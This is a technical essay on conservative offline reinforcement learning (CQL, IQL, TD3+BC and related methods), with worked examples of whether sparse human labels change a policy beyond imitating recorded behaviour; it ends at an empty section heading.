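# Does Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning Generalise Human Labels Beyond Imitation?

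## Offline learning, imitation and the human label

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record contains the actions of a person, an older program or both, with numerical scores for how well things went. The program does not act while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason for accepting this limit, which is that letting a half-trained program gather its own experience is expensive or dangerous in robotics, healthcare and driving.

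The reward in offline learning sometimes comes from human labels, which are people's judgements of a single step, a segment or a whole episode. People have limited time, so most of a large record may be unlabelled. Common offline methods are also conservative, meaning that they keep the program close to the recorded behaviour. If they keep it close enough, the program copies the record and the labels make no difference. The question is whether a few labels can still change what the program does in the many situations that nobody judged.

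### States, actions and backups

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is what the actor does in that state. The environment then returns a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. These four items make up a transition, and a run of transitions from start to finish is an episode, or trajectory. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\beta$, is the mixture of action choices that produced the data.

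The simplest way to learn from such data is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

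To compare actions, most methods learn a critic, $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. A companion function $V(s)$ averages over the actions available in the state. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what usually happens there. The critic learns through backups, which set the value of a step from its own reward and the estimated value of the next state:

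$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose a person gives the last step of a four-step episode a label of 1, and the other steps count as 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a critic that starts at zero, the first round of backups gives the last step a value of 1. The next round gives the third step 0.9, and two more rounds give the second step 0.81 and the first 0.729. This process, called credit propagation, gives positive values to three steps that received no positive label.

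What the critic learns depends on which next action $a'$ goes into the formula. If $a'$ is the recorded action, the critic learns the value of continuing as the behaviour policy did. If $a'$ is the action with the highest estimated value, the critic learns the value of choosing well from then on. The second option has more potential, but it also causes problems in offline learning.

### Why the critic overrates missing actions

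Suppose the data for some state contain two actions, worth 0.5 and 0.4. The critic is trained on examples of both, so its estimates for them are roughly correct. Ten other actions, each worth 0.2, were possible but do not appear in the data, so the critic's estimates for them scatter widely around 0.2. The highest of these ten estimates may well exceed 0.5. A policy that maximises estimated value then picks that action, and the backup carries the inflated estimate into the value of the preceding state.

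An online learner would try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot test its estimate this way. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) use the established name for this problem, extrapolation error. In *Offline reinforcement learning*, Kumar and Singh (2021) show standard algorithms whose real return was negative while the critic's estimate reached about $10^{10}$ in some cases.

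Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, write the problem in a form that is useful for thinking about labels. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that the critic makes at each backup, and assume for simplicity that it depends only on the data. The learned critic then equals the true one plus a second sum:

$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

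Backups carry errors in the value estimates to earlier states just as they carry a person's judgement, so an error acts like a false label. Sparse labels make this worse because only a few transitions hold a true signal, while any transition can hold an error.

### Three kinds of conservatism

One remedy adds a cloning term to the policy's objective. Fujimoto and Gu did this to TD3, an existing online algorithm, and named the result TD3+BC:

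$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean } |Q|}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\pi(s)$ is the single action that the policy outputs. The first term pulls the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high value, and the second pulls it towards the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ matters when people supply the rewards, because their rating scale is arbitrary and the division keeps the balance between the two terms the same whether they score out of 10 or 100. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) show in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the squared term amounts to an anchor at the mean recorded action. The mean can be a poor anchor, because if half the operators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the mean action steers straight into it.

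*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) calls this type of objective DDPG+BC, after an older relative of TD3, and writes the cloning term as a log-probability.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy's objective alone and changes the critic. The most used version, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is

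$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{backup})^2\big]$$

The last term fits the critic to the backup in the usual way. The bracketed term lowers a soft maximum of the critic's values over all actions and raises the values of actions in the data, so actions without support in the data end up with low values. If $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability the learned critic does not overestimate the policy's expected value at the states in the data.

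The bracket is also the behaviour cloning loss, the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over recorded actions, for a policy that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. So CQL also contains imitation, but in the critic's loss, and it applies in every recorded state, whether or not anyone labelled that state.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids the missing actions altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit two functions in alternation, both on recorded actions only:

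$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big], \qquad \min_Q\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

In the first loss, with $\tau = 0.9$, a recorded action worth more than $V(s)$ counts nine times as heavily as one worth less, so $V(s)$ settles near the value of the best recorded action. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and the critic estimates the value of the behaviour policy. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the value of the best choice among recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1. The second loss averages over chance in the environment, so an action is not rated highly just because it once had a lucky outcome.

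IQL still needs policy extraction, the step that turns a critic into a policy. It uses advantage-weighted cloning, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, had introduced with a simpler value estimate. The policy copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight that grows with its advantage. For a temperature $T$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{T}\Big)$$

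The labels can change the relative probabilities of actions that the behaviour policy took, but an action it never took has $\beta(a \mid s) = 0$ and keeps probability zero, however good it is.

The coefficients in these papers run in opposite directions, sometimes under the same letter.

| Objective | Coefficient in the paper | A larger value means |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu) | $\alpha$, on the value term | less cloning |
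| DDPG+BC (Park and colleagues) | $\alpha$, on the cloning term | more cloning |
| CQL (Kumar and colleagues) | $\alpha$, on the critic penalty | more conservatism |
| Policy extraction in IQL (Kostrikov and colleagues) | $\beta$, multiplies the advantage | less cloning |
| Advantage-weighted regression (Peng and colleagues) | $\beta$, divides the advantage | more cloning |

Penalty strength here means how strongly training holds the policy or the critic to the data, so a stronger penalty always brings the result closer to cloning. IQL's $\tau$ is a separate setting that controls how much improvement in later choices is built into the backups.

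New methods still start from these objectives. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the value term and changes only the behavioural penalty. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a uniform penalty on the critic with a correction relative to the behaviour policy's value, because a critic can also be too pessimistic.

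### Three routes from a label to other states

Backups along recorded transitions are one way to generalise a label beyond imitation. Kumar and Singh describe a robot that had learned to take an object out of an open drawer but failed when the drawer was closed. The researchers also had unlabelled recordings of the robot doing other things in the same setting, including opening drawers. They gave every transition in these recordings a reward of zero and trained CQL on both collections. The backups propagated value from the successful grasp to the open drawer, and from there into the recordings that ended with an open drawer. On a real robot, the resulting policy opened the drawer and took the object out in 7 of 8 trials, while the strongest cloning baseline failed every time.

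Eight trials is a small number, but the mechanism is clear. It works only if some recorded path leads from the unlabelled state to a labelled one. The zeros filled in for missing rewards were accurate because the only reward was 1 for finishing the task. If people rate behaviour on a scale, filling in zeros for missing ratings would wrongly train the critic to treat unrated behaviour as worthless.

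Another way to generalise human labels is to train a reward model, a network that learns from the labelled examples to predict people's labels and then fills in the missing ones. All the generalising happens before reinforcement learning begins, and the data need not contain a path between labelled and unlabelled states. A model trained on rated grasps can score an unrated grasp in a different room. Errors in the predicted labels then enter the backups as if they were human judgements. In 2021, Kumar and Singh still listed how well offline methods work with rewards learned from data as an open question.

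The remaining route is the network itself. Critics and policies are usually neural networks, which tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an update at one state also changes the values and action probabilities at similar states. This happens even if no recorded path connects the states, and even if their similarity is irrelevant to the task. The effect disappears in a small problem where a table stores each state separately.

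Of the ways a label can change behaviour outside the labelled data, only value backups are specific to reinforcement learning. A cloned policy is also a network that treats similar states alike, and a reward model can also be used to select good episodes for cloning. A change in behaviour outside the labelled data therefore does not by itself show which of these mechanisms produced it.

### Where to look for an effect

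An unlabelled state is in the data but has no label of its own, while an unseen state is not in the data. Kumar and colleagues point out that backups use only states in the data, since each $s'$ comes from the dataset. Credit propagation can therefore assign a value to an unlabelled state, but not by itself to an unseen one. The policy may still encounter unseen states once it starts to act. Its behaviour there depends on how the networks generalise from the states in the data, so a method could propagate labels perfectly through the whole dataset and still fail in an unseen state.

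A label can also change the critic without changing the policy. Suppose every recorded action in some state leads to the same labelled success. The label raises the value of all of them equally, their advantages stay at zero, and advantage-weighted cloning copies the recorded mixture of actions. A label changes behaviour in a state only if it changes the value of some actions there more than others.

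Even a large and correct difference in value may not lead the policy to the better action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy task with one decision and an exact critic. The best action is (0, 0), while the 10,000 recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). The cloning term in TD3+BC kept its policy away from the best action.

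Advantage-weighted cloning has a different weak point. Its weights are always positive, so training pushes the policy towards every recorded action to some degree. In continuous control, a recorded state may occur only once, leaving no other recorded action in that state to compare with the one taken. Park and colleagues note that a flexible enough network can memorise all the state-action pairs and revert to unweighted cloning.

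The methods also differ in whether the penalty affects the critic. In IQL, the policy has no influence on the value estimates, so a strong penalty during policy extraction does not change the critic. In TD3+BC, the policy supplies the next action for each backup, so keeping the policy close to the data also changes the value estimates.

### What a method has to beat

Plain behaviour cloning, the obvious comparison, does not use the labels. A method that outperforms it shows that the labels help, but much simpler methods can show this too.

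Filtered cloning is the simplest of them. It clones only the episodes whose return reaches some threshold $b$. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as a weight of 1 for each step in an episode with a return of at least $b$, and 0 otherwise. The method uses no critic and no backups. Even so, a single label on an episode affects what the policy copies at every step, including the steps that nobody judged individually.

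Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2021 that, over nine simulated locomotion datasets, plain cloning scored 466.7 points in total, cloning the best 10% of the data scored 666.2, and CQL, the best method in the comparison, scored 698.5. Discarding bad episodes was therefore enough to achieve most of the apparent gain over imitation, although it recovered far less of the gain on maze tasks in the same comparison.

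One-step methods are a harder test. They train a critic to evaluate the behaviour policy, using the recorded next action in each backup, and then improve on that policy once. The backups in multi-step methods assume that later choices will improve too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in 2021 that a single step often beat the published results of more elaborate methods, partly because the critic's errors have less chance to build up. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) accordingly counts both filtered cloning and one-step improvement as forms of cloning that also use reward.

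An invented example distinguishes the four. A delivery robot starts at a loading bay, and a person scores each episode at its end. In ten episodes, the robot takes the outside path and scores 0.3. In ten others, it takes the corridor to a junction, turns the wrong way and scores 0. In two more, it starts at the junction instead, turns the right way and scores 1. Rewards are not discounted.

Plain cloning picks the path or the corridor with equal probability. Filtered cloning with a threshold of 0.3 drops the ten failures, which leaves only the outside path from the bay. A one-step critic averages over what happened at the junction, where 2 turns in 12 were correct, so it values the corridor at about 0.17 and the policy again takes the path. A multi-step critic values the corridor as if the robot will turn correctly at the junction. This gives the corridor a value of 1, so the robot goes that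 way. Every action in the resulting route is in the data, but no recorded episode contains the whole route. Combining parts of different trajectories like this is called stitching, and it takes the policy beyond imitation.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the same contrast in a toy U-shaped maze with a reward only at the goal. The data contained one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step values shrank quickly with distance from the goal because the random trajectories diluted them, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ learned values close to the true optimal ones.

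A multi-step method that only ties with a one-step method has shown no benefit from assuming better choices later on. A one-step critic also passes labels back to earlier states, so the tie does not show that the labels affected only the states that people labelled. Testing for a wider effect requires training the same method with and without the labels and comparing what the two policies do in the unlabelled states.

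## Calculations and proofs on the strength of the penalty

In a small enough problem, we can work out by hand how a label affects the policy. Suppose a dataset contains 105 episodes, 100 of which start in state A. In 80 of these the actor chooses *stop*, which ends the episode, and a person labels that step 0.3. In the other 20 it chooses *move*, which has no label and leads to state M, where it turns *left* and the episode ends with a label of 0. The remaining five episodes start in state B and also reach M, but there the actor turns *right* and the episode ends with a label of 1. The discount is 0.9.

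The best plan from A is to move and then turn right, which is worth 0.9. No recorded episode contains this plan. To find it, a method has to pass credit from five episodes that never visited A back to a step that nobody judged.

Averaging the recorded returns gives *move* a value of 0, because all 20 episodes that included it ended in failure. A one-step critic pools the 25 visits to M. The agent turned right on five of them, so M is worth 0.2 and *move* is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Full backups value M as if the policy will turn right there, which makes *move* worth 0.9, the only one of the three values higher than the 0.3 for stopping. If the five labels of 1 were 0 instead, *move* would be worth 0 under all three methods, so the values 0.18 and 0.9 come entirely from those labels.

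IQL covers the range between the one-step value and the full backup. In this example its value for M solves

$$\tau \cdot 0.2\,(1 - V) = (1-\tau)\cdot 0.8\,V,$$

where 0.2 and 0.8 are the recorded shares of *right* and *left*. The resulting value of *move* is 0.18 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.33 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.62 at $\tau = 0.9$. It overtakes *stop* at $\tau = 2/3$.

### Adding a penalty

These sums leave out the pull towards the recorded behaviour. One common way to add it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$. It is zero when the policy copies the data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on actions that are rare in the data. Suppose a method subtracts $\lambda$ times this divergence at every decision, in the backup as well as in the policy. The value of a state and the best policy are then

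$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) \propto \beta(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

The policy has the same form as ideal advantage-weighted cloning, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. Choi and colleagues write it with a coefficient $h = 1/\lambda$. $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action as $\lambda$ approaches 0, and the average over recorded actions as $\lambda$ grows.

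| $\lambda$ | Value of *move* at A | Probability of *move* at A | The same if *right* had label 0 | Probability of *right* at M | Expected discounted reward from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.755 | 0.960 | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.405 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.279 |
| Cloning | – | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.276 |

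Credit reaches A at every penalty strength, because the value of M never falls below its recorded average of 0.2, so *move* is always worth at least 0.18. A stronger penalty shrinks the extra value that comes from expecting a better choice at M. For large $\lambda$ this extra is about $0.16/(2\lambda)$ at M, where 0.16 is the variance of the two outcomes. The change in the policy shrinks at a similar rate. At $\lambda = 10$ both probabilities are within 0.02 of the recorded ones, so the policy is almost a clone even though the critic has learned from the labels.

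The critic values *move* above *stop* when $\lambda$ is below about 0.75, but the policy chooses *move* more than half the time only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.21. Between these thresholds, the policy mostly chooses *stop* because most actions in the data are *stop*.

Comparing the policy with a clone can hide part of a label's effect. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the label on *right* nearly doubles the policy's probability of moving, from 0.121 with that label set to 0 to 0.223. Cloning moves with probability 0.2, so the policy differs little from it, because the label of 0.3 on *stop* makes moving less likely. At $\lambda = 1$, the policy earns more than cloning, 0.312 against 0.276, but all of this gain comes from M, where the competing actions have labels of their own. At A, the policy moves slightly less often than in the data.

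Unlike TD3+BC, this penalty does not adjust to the label scale. If people scored out of 10 instead of 1, $\lambda = 1$ would give the probabilities in the row for $\lambda = 0.1$.

A penalty that does little harm one decision before a label can remove most of the label's credit a few decisions earlier. Suppose the route contained three junctions like M, each with a useful action that the data took 20% of the time and a worthless alternative. With full backups, the step before the first junction would be worth 0.73. It would be worth 0.34 with $\lambda = 0.1$, about 0.01 with $\lambda = 1$, and 0.006 with a one-step critic. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each rare choice lowers the value by roughly $\lambda \log 5$, or 0.16, on top of the discount.

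For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$ and an inverse temperature of 3 for locomotion, and $\tau = 0.9$ and an inverse temperature of 10 for mazes. In the example, *move* has a probability of 0.22 under the locomotion settings and 0.86 under the maze settings. The example does not predict their results, because they rescaled their rewards, but it shows that IQL can come close to cloning under one ordinary configuration and stitch under another.

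### When the shared state is only similar

All of this credit passes through M, because episodes from A and B both visit it. If M is split into two states that look alike, episodes from A reach M₁, where the data contain only *left*, and episodes from B reach M₂, where the data contain only *right*. In a table with a separate entry for each state, M₁ and *move* then both have value 0 for any $\lambda$ or $\tau$. The probability of *move* falls to the figures in the column where *right* has label 0. The five successes no longer affect A, and weakening the penalty only makes the policy stop more reliably.

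A neural network can restore the link by treating M₁ and M₂ as nearly the same input. If it treats them as identical, the values are again those in the table. This helps if the two states differ only in, say, the lighting. It is a mistake if turning right at M₁ leads into a wall, and nothing in the labels would reveal the difference.

Conservatism can also hinder this kind of generalisation. Nobody turned right at M₁, so an accurate estimate of the behaviour policy gives that action zero probability there. CQL's penalty then lowers the action's value. The label on *right* at M₂ may still affect A, depending on how finely the critic and the behaviour estimate distinguish M₁ from M₂. Since states in continuous control seldom recur exactly, the split version is closer to real robot data than the original.

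### When a multi-step method gives a one-step policy

In the KL example, the backups become one-step backups only as the penalty goes to infinity. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proves that a penalty on the critic can do this at a finite strength. The paper studies a multi-step method whose backups use the learned policy's next actions. When the penalty coefficient is exactly 1, this method has the same policy objective as a one-step method.

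Their algorithm resembles CQL but treats the critic as a classifier. Rewards are positive, so $Q/(Q+1)$ lies between 0 and 1, and training fits it with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. The penalty lowers $\log(Q+1)$ on the policy's actions and raises it on recorded actions. At coefficient 1, the part that raises recorded actions cancels one term of the ordinary loss. The minimum of what remains gives the update

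$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The ratio in front shrinks the value of any action that the policy takes more often than the data did. To see where repeated updates lead, define a rescaled critic $\tilde{Q} = Q\,\pi/\beta$. Substituting it into the update puts a factor $\beta/\pi$ inside the average over next actions. Averaging over $\pi$ with weight $\beta/\pi$ is the same as averaging over $\beta$, so

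$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\beta}\big[\tilde{Q}(s',a')\big].$$

This is the standard backup for the behaviour policy, and it converges to that policy's value, $Q^\beta$. The original critic therefore converges to $Q^\beta(s,a)\,\beta(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. The policy maximises the expected logarithm of this quantity, which is $\log Q^\beta + \log\beta - \log\pi$. That is a one-step objective with a KL penalty, and its solution is $\pi \propto \beta\, Q^\beta$.

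In the worked example, the policy corrects its mistake at M, but this does not raise the value of *move* at A. The proof needs positive rewards, so *left* gets a tiny positive label instead of 0. At M, the policy learns to turn right almost every time. The penalised critic gives *right* a value of only 1 × 0.2/1 = 0.2, because the policy now takes it five times as often as the data did. The backup to A is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the same as the one-step value. At A, *move* gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.18 and *stop* a weight of 0.8 × 0.3, so the policy moves with probability 0.13, less often than a clone would.

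The theorem assumes a finite table of states and actions, exact backups and a policy that takes only actions with support in the data. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Eysenbach and colleagues found that simply alternating between critic and policy updates did not converge, so they had to train the critic against a moving average of the policy. The theorem does not apply to CQL, because CQL uses a squared error instead of cross-entropy and penalises $Q$ directly.

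An extension covers other coefficients by mixing the learned policy with the behaviour policy. The critic again recovers the behaviour policy's value times a ratio if the same mixture appears in both the penalty and the backup. In this construction, a weaker penalty therefore means that the backup uses more recorded next actions. The extension does not show that an ordinary multi-step method with a weak penalty is equivalent to a one-step method.

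### Tests of the equivalence

In 2023, Eysenbach and colleagues first tested their own algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions. In three settings, the action probabilities of the one-step and critic-penalised versions matched almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.999. The penalty did harm in one of these settings, where the behaviour policy's values were misleading and both versions learned the same inferior policy. It helped in another, where the data consisted of a single ten-step route to the goal and copying was the right thing to do. There, an unpenalised learner overrated actions missing from the data and took them, while both conservative versions copied the route and reached the goal.

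In a separate test of CQL itself, the researchers placed a state with a reward of −10 next to the goal, which had a reward of +1, and collected ten random trajectories of 100 steps. The random behaviour policy often enters the bad state when it is near the goal, so its values are low throughout that area. One-step learning moves away from the goal in three cells where the best policy moves towards it. CQL with a large coefficient did the same, while with a small coefficient it behaved like ordinary Q-learning, which goes to the goal.

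In this grid, CQL's most probable action pointed the wrong way, so CQL does not simply blend the random behaviour policy with the best policy. With such a blend, the best action would still be the most probable in every cell, but with a lower probability. The KL penalty has a similar effect in the worked example, where the critic itself assigns a higher value to *stop* than to *move* when $\lambda$ is above about 0.75.

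Eysenbach and colleagues then generated 100 variants of the grid with random positions for the good and bad states. In the states where CQL departed from the reward-maximising action, they counted how often it agreed with the one-step policy. In the vast majority of variants, agreement was clearly above the 20% expected from random choice. When they varied the coefficient on the original grid, the match was closest at a moderate value of 10 and weaker at very large values, where CQL moves towards the random behaviour policy. For their own algorithm, the closest match was at 1, as the theorem predicts. The value of 10 for CQL was measured on only one kind of grid and may not give the closest match elsewhere.

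The final tests used four datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data for simulated control tasks, with default settings. CQL's policy objective has no explicit cloning term. This implementation did start with a cloning phase, but the analysis excluded it. The distance between CQL's actions and the recorded ones fell during training on all four datasets, though on one it rose again after 500,000 steps. Penalising the policy directly reduced the distance to about a third of CQL's. A critic penalty therefore pulls the policy towards the data on continuous tasks. The tests did not show that CQL and the one-step method choose the same actions on these tasks. In maze results from Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, CQL scored 303.6 points over six mazes and a one-step method scored 125.3, which suggests that the two often choose different actions.

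### CQL's lower bound

Eysenbach and colleagues' penalty multiplies the critic's values by a ratio, while CQL's subtracts from them. For the version of CQL that lowers values on the policy's own actions, minimising the loss in a table gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{backup} - \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\Big).$$

Averaged over the policy, the amount subtracted in a state is $\alpha D(s)$, with $D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)^2/\beta(a\mid s) - 1$. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this gap as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is zero only when they match. The backups then accumulate the subtractions along the route. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

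$$\hat{V}^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] + \text{sampling error}.$$

If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, the critic's estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so in theory a large $\alpha$ is needed only where data are scarce. With exact backups, any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

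The bound holds for the average over the policy's actions, not for each action. In the worked example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy always turns right at M, and the critic values *right* at 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. For *left*, the ratio $\pi/\beta$ is 0, so the critic adds 0.1 and gives a known failure a positive value. The policy never turns left, so its average is still below the true value of 1.

Kumar and colleagues also show that this procedure is equivalent to maximising the return in the recorded data minus the accumulated penalty. In the example, the probability of *move* at A is 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.39 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.19 at $\alpha = 1$. CQL follows the same pattern as the KL penalty, but its $\alpha$ is on a different scale. A further theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most a small margin, which depends on sampling error.

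These guarantees protect against false optimism, but they don't require any credit to reach an unlabelled step. A critic that valued everything in the worked example at 0 would satisfy the lower bound, and a clone is never worse than the behaviour policy it copies. Testing whether labels generalise requires measuring how far a method exceeds these minimums.

In practice, the penalty may also be weaker than the proofs require. In D4RL tests by Eysenbach and colleagues, CQL overestimated the actual return on two of the four datasets, while the one-step critic underestimated it on all four. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that coefficients that give good returns may be too weak to guarantee the bound, or that training had not converged. Coefficients that weak leave more room for multi-step improvement but do not guarantee the bound.

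### Excess pessimism and ways around it

The subtraction can be severe for good actions that are rare. A policy that always takes one action has $D(s) = 1/\beta(a\mid s) - 1$, which is 1 if that action was taken half the time in the data, 9 if a tenth of the time and 99 if a hundredth. Adding random behaviour to expert data makes the expert's choices rarer, so the penalty on following them grows. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2021 that CQL's scores fell on two locomotion tasks as the share of random data rose. This is a concern for human labels because the successes that people mark may be a small fraction of a large, mixed dataset.

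The simplest remedy is a weaker penalty, but the critic's errors limit how weak it can be. In 2026, Choi and colleagues varied the penalty in TD3+BC on nine locomotion datasets, measuring its weakness by $T$, half the coefficient on the value term. The average score was 62.6 at $T = 0.1$ and peaked at $T = 1.5$. It then fell, averaging 41.9 for $1.5 < T \leq 10$ and 19.3 for $10 < T \leq 40$. The worked example has no such decline because its critic is exact. Choi and colleagues also show that several small steps, each anchored to the previous policy, can reach policies that no single penalised step can.

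*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but changes the backup. Its method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, follows the recorded trajectory for several transitions, rather than one, before relying on the critic. It averages over different lengths with a weight, written $\kappa$ here to distinguish it from the penalty $\lambda$. The paper calls this multi-step learning, where "multi-step" refers to the number of transitions in a backup, but a longer backup along recorded actions brings the critic closer to a one-step critic.

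Without the conservative penalty, and with a fixed behaviour policy, the backup converges to the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with weight $\kappa$ and the learned policy with weight $1-\kappa$. In the worked example, if the learned policy always turns right at M, this makes *move* worth

$$0.9\,\big(\kappa \cdot 0.2 + (1-\kappa)\cdot 1\big).$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the value is 0.54, and it stays above 0.3 until $\kappa$ reaches 0.83. The formula treats the next action at M as independent of where the episode came from, but in this dataset every episode from A turned left. Backups along the actual trajectories would give $0.9(1-\kappa)$, which falls below 0.3 at $\kappa = 0.67$. At $\kappa = 1$ they would give 0, the same as averaging recorded returns. Later actions are also likely to depend on earlier ones in records that pool several operators, because an operator who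 made one choice early may tend to make a particular choice later.

Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of backup leads to an optimal policy if the behaviour policy slowly follows the improving one. A fixed dataset cannot meet this condition, so offline the backup keeps the values biased towards those of the behaviour policy. This bias lets Kim and Oh control overestimation with only a small CQL penalty.

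CPQL's estimate is provably a lower bound on the mixture policy's value if $\alpha$ is large enough, and the mixture provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy. There is also a bound on how far the mixture's return falls below the best possible return. One part of this bound grows with $\kappa$ and with the difference between the behaviour policy and the best policy. Another grows with $\alpha$ and shrinks as $\kappa$ rises. A large $\kappa$ is therefore a good choice if the recorded behaviour was already good, but a poor one if the aim is to move far from it. These results apply to the mixture, not to the learned policy alone.

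In experiments on a simulated two-legged walker, Kim and Oh varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5. CQL's scores changed sharply, while CPQL's varied less and were good even at small values of $\alpha$. Over 15 locomotion datasets, CPQL's scores totalled 1,252.1 and CQL's 1,010.2. Over six maze datasets, the totals were 397.6 and 303.6. Most of that gain came from the two largest mazes, where CPQL scored 41.6 and 46.6, compared with 15.8 and 14.9 for CQL. These mazes have sparse rewards and few or no good complete routes in the data, so a moderate pull towards recorded behaviour in the backup did not prevent stitching. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a label, since no one retrained CPQL without the rewards. Kim and Oh add that longer backups can hurt performance on low-quality data, where ordinary ones may be preferable.

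*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* replaces the uniform penalty with a limit on how many times the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. It argues that a strong penalty in every state leaves the policy about as good as the data, that a weak one lets errors build up over a long episode, and that only a few decisions matter much. The critic takes the remaining budget as an extra input. Each backup uses the higher of two values, one for following the behaviour policy and keeping the budget, and the other for choosing the best action and using one unit.

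In the worked example, a budget of zero gives cloning, with an expected reward of 0.276 from A. With a budget of one, the policy could choose freely at A, where *stop* would earn 0.3, but it does better to copy the data at A and use its one free choice at M, which earns 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. With a budget of two, the policy can take the full route and earn 0.9. The label on *right* affects the policy's behaviour at A even with a budget of one. If the label were 0, copying the data at A would earn only 0.24, and the policy would do better to use its free choice to always stop there. With the label at 1, the policy needs a budget of two before it chooses *move* every time. On simulated locomotion tasks, the paper reports that cloning with a single well-placed departure worked surprisingly well.

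## Proofs that compare offline reinforcement learning with imitation

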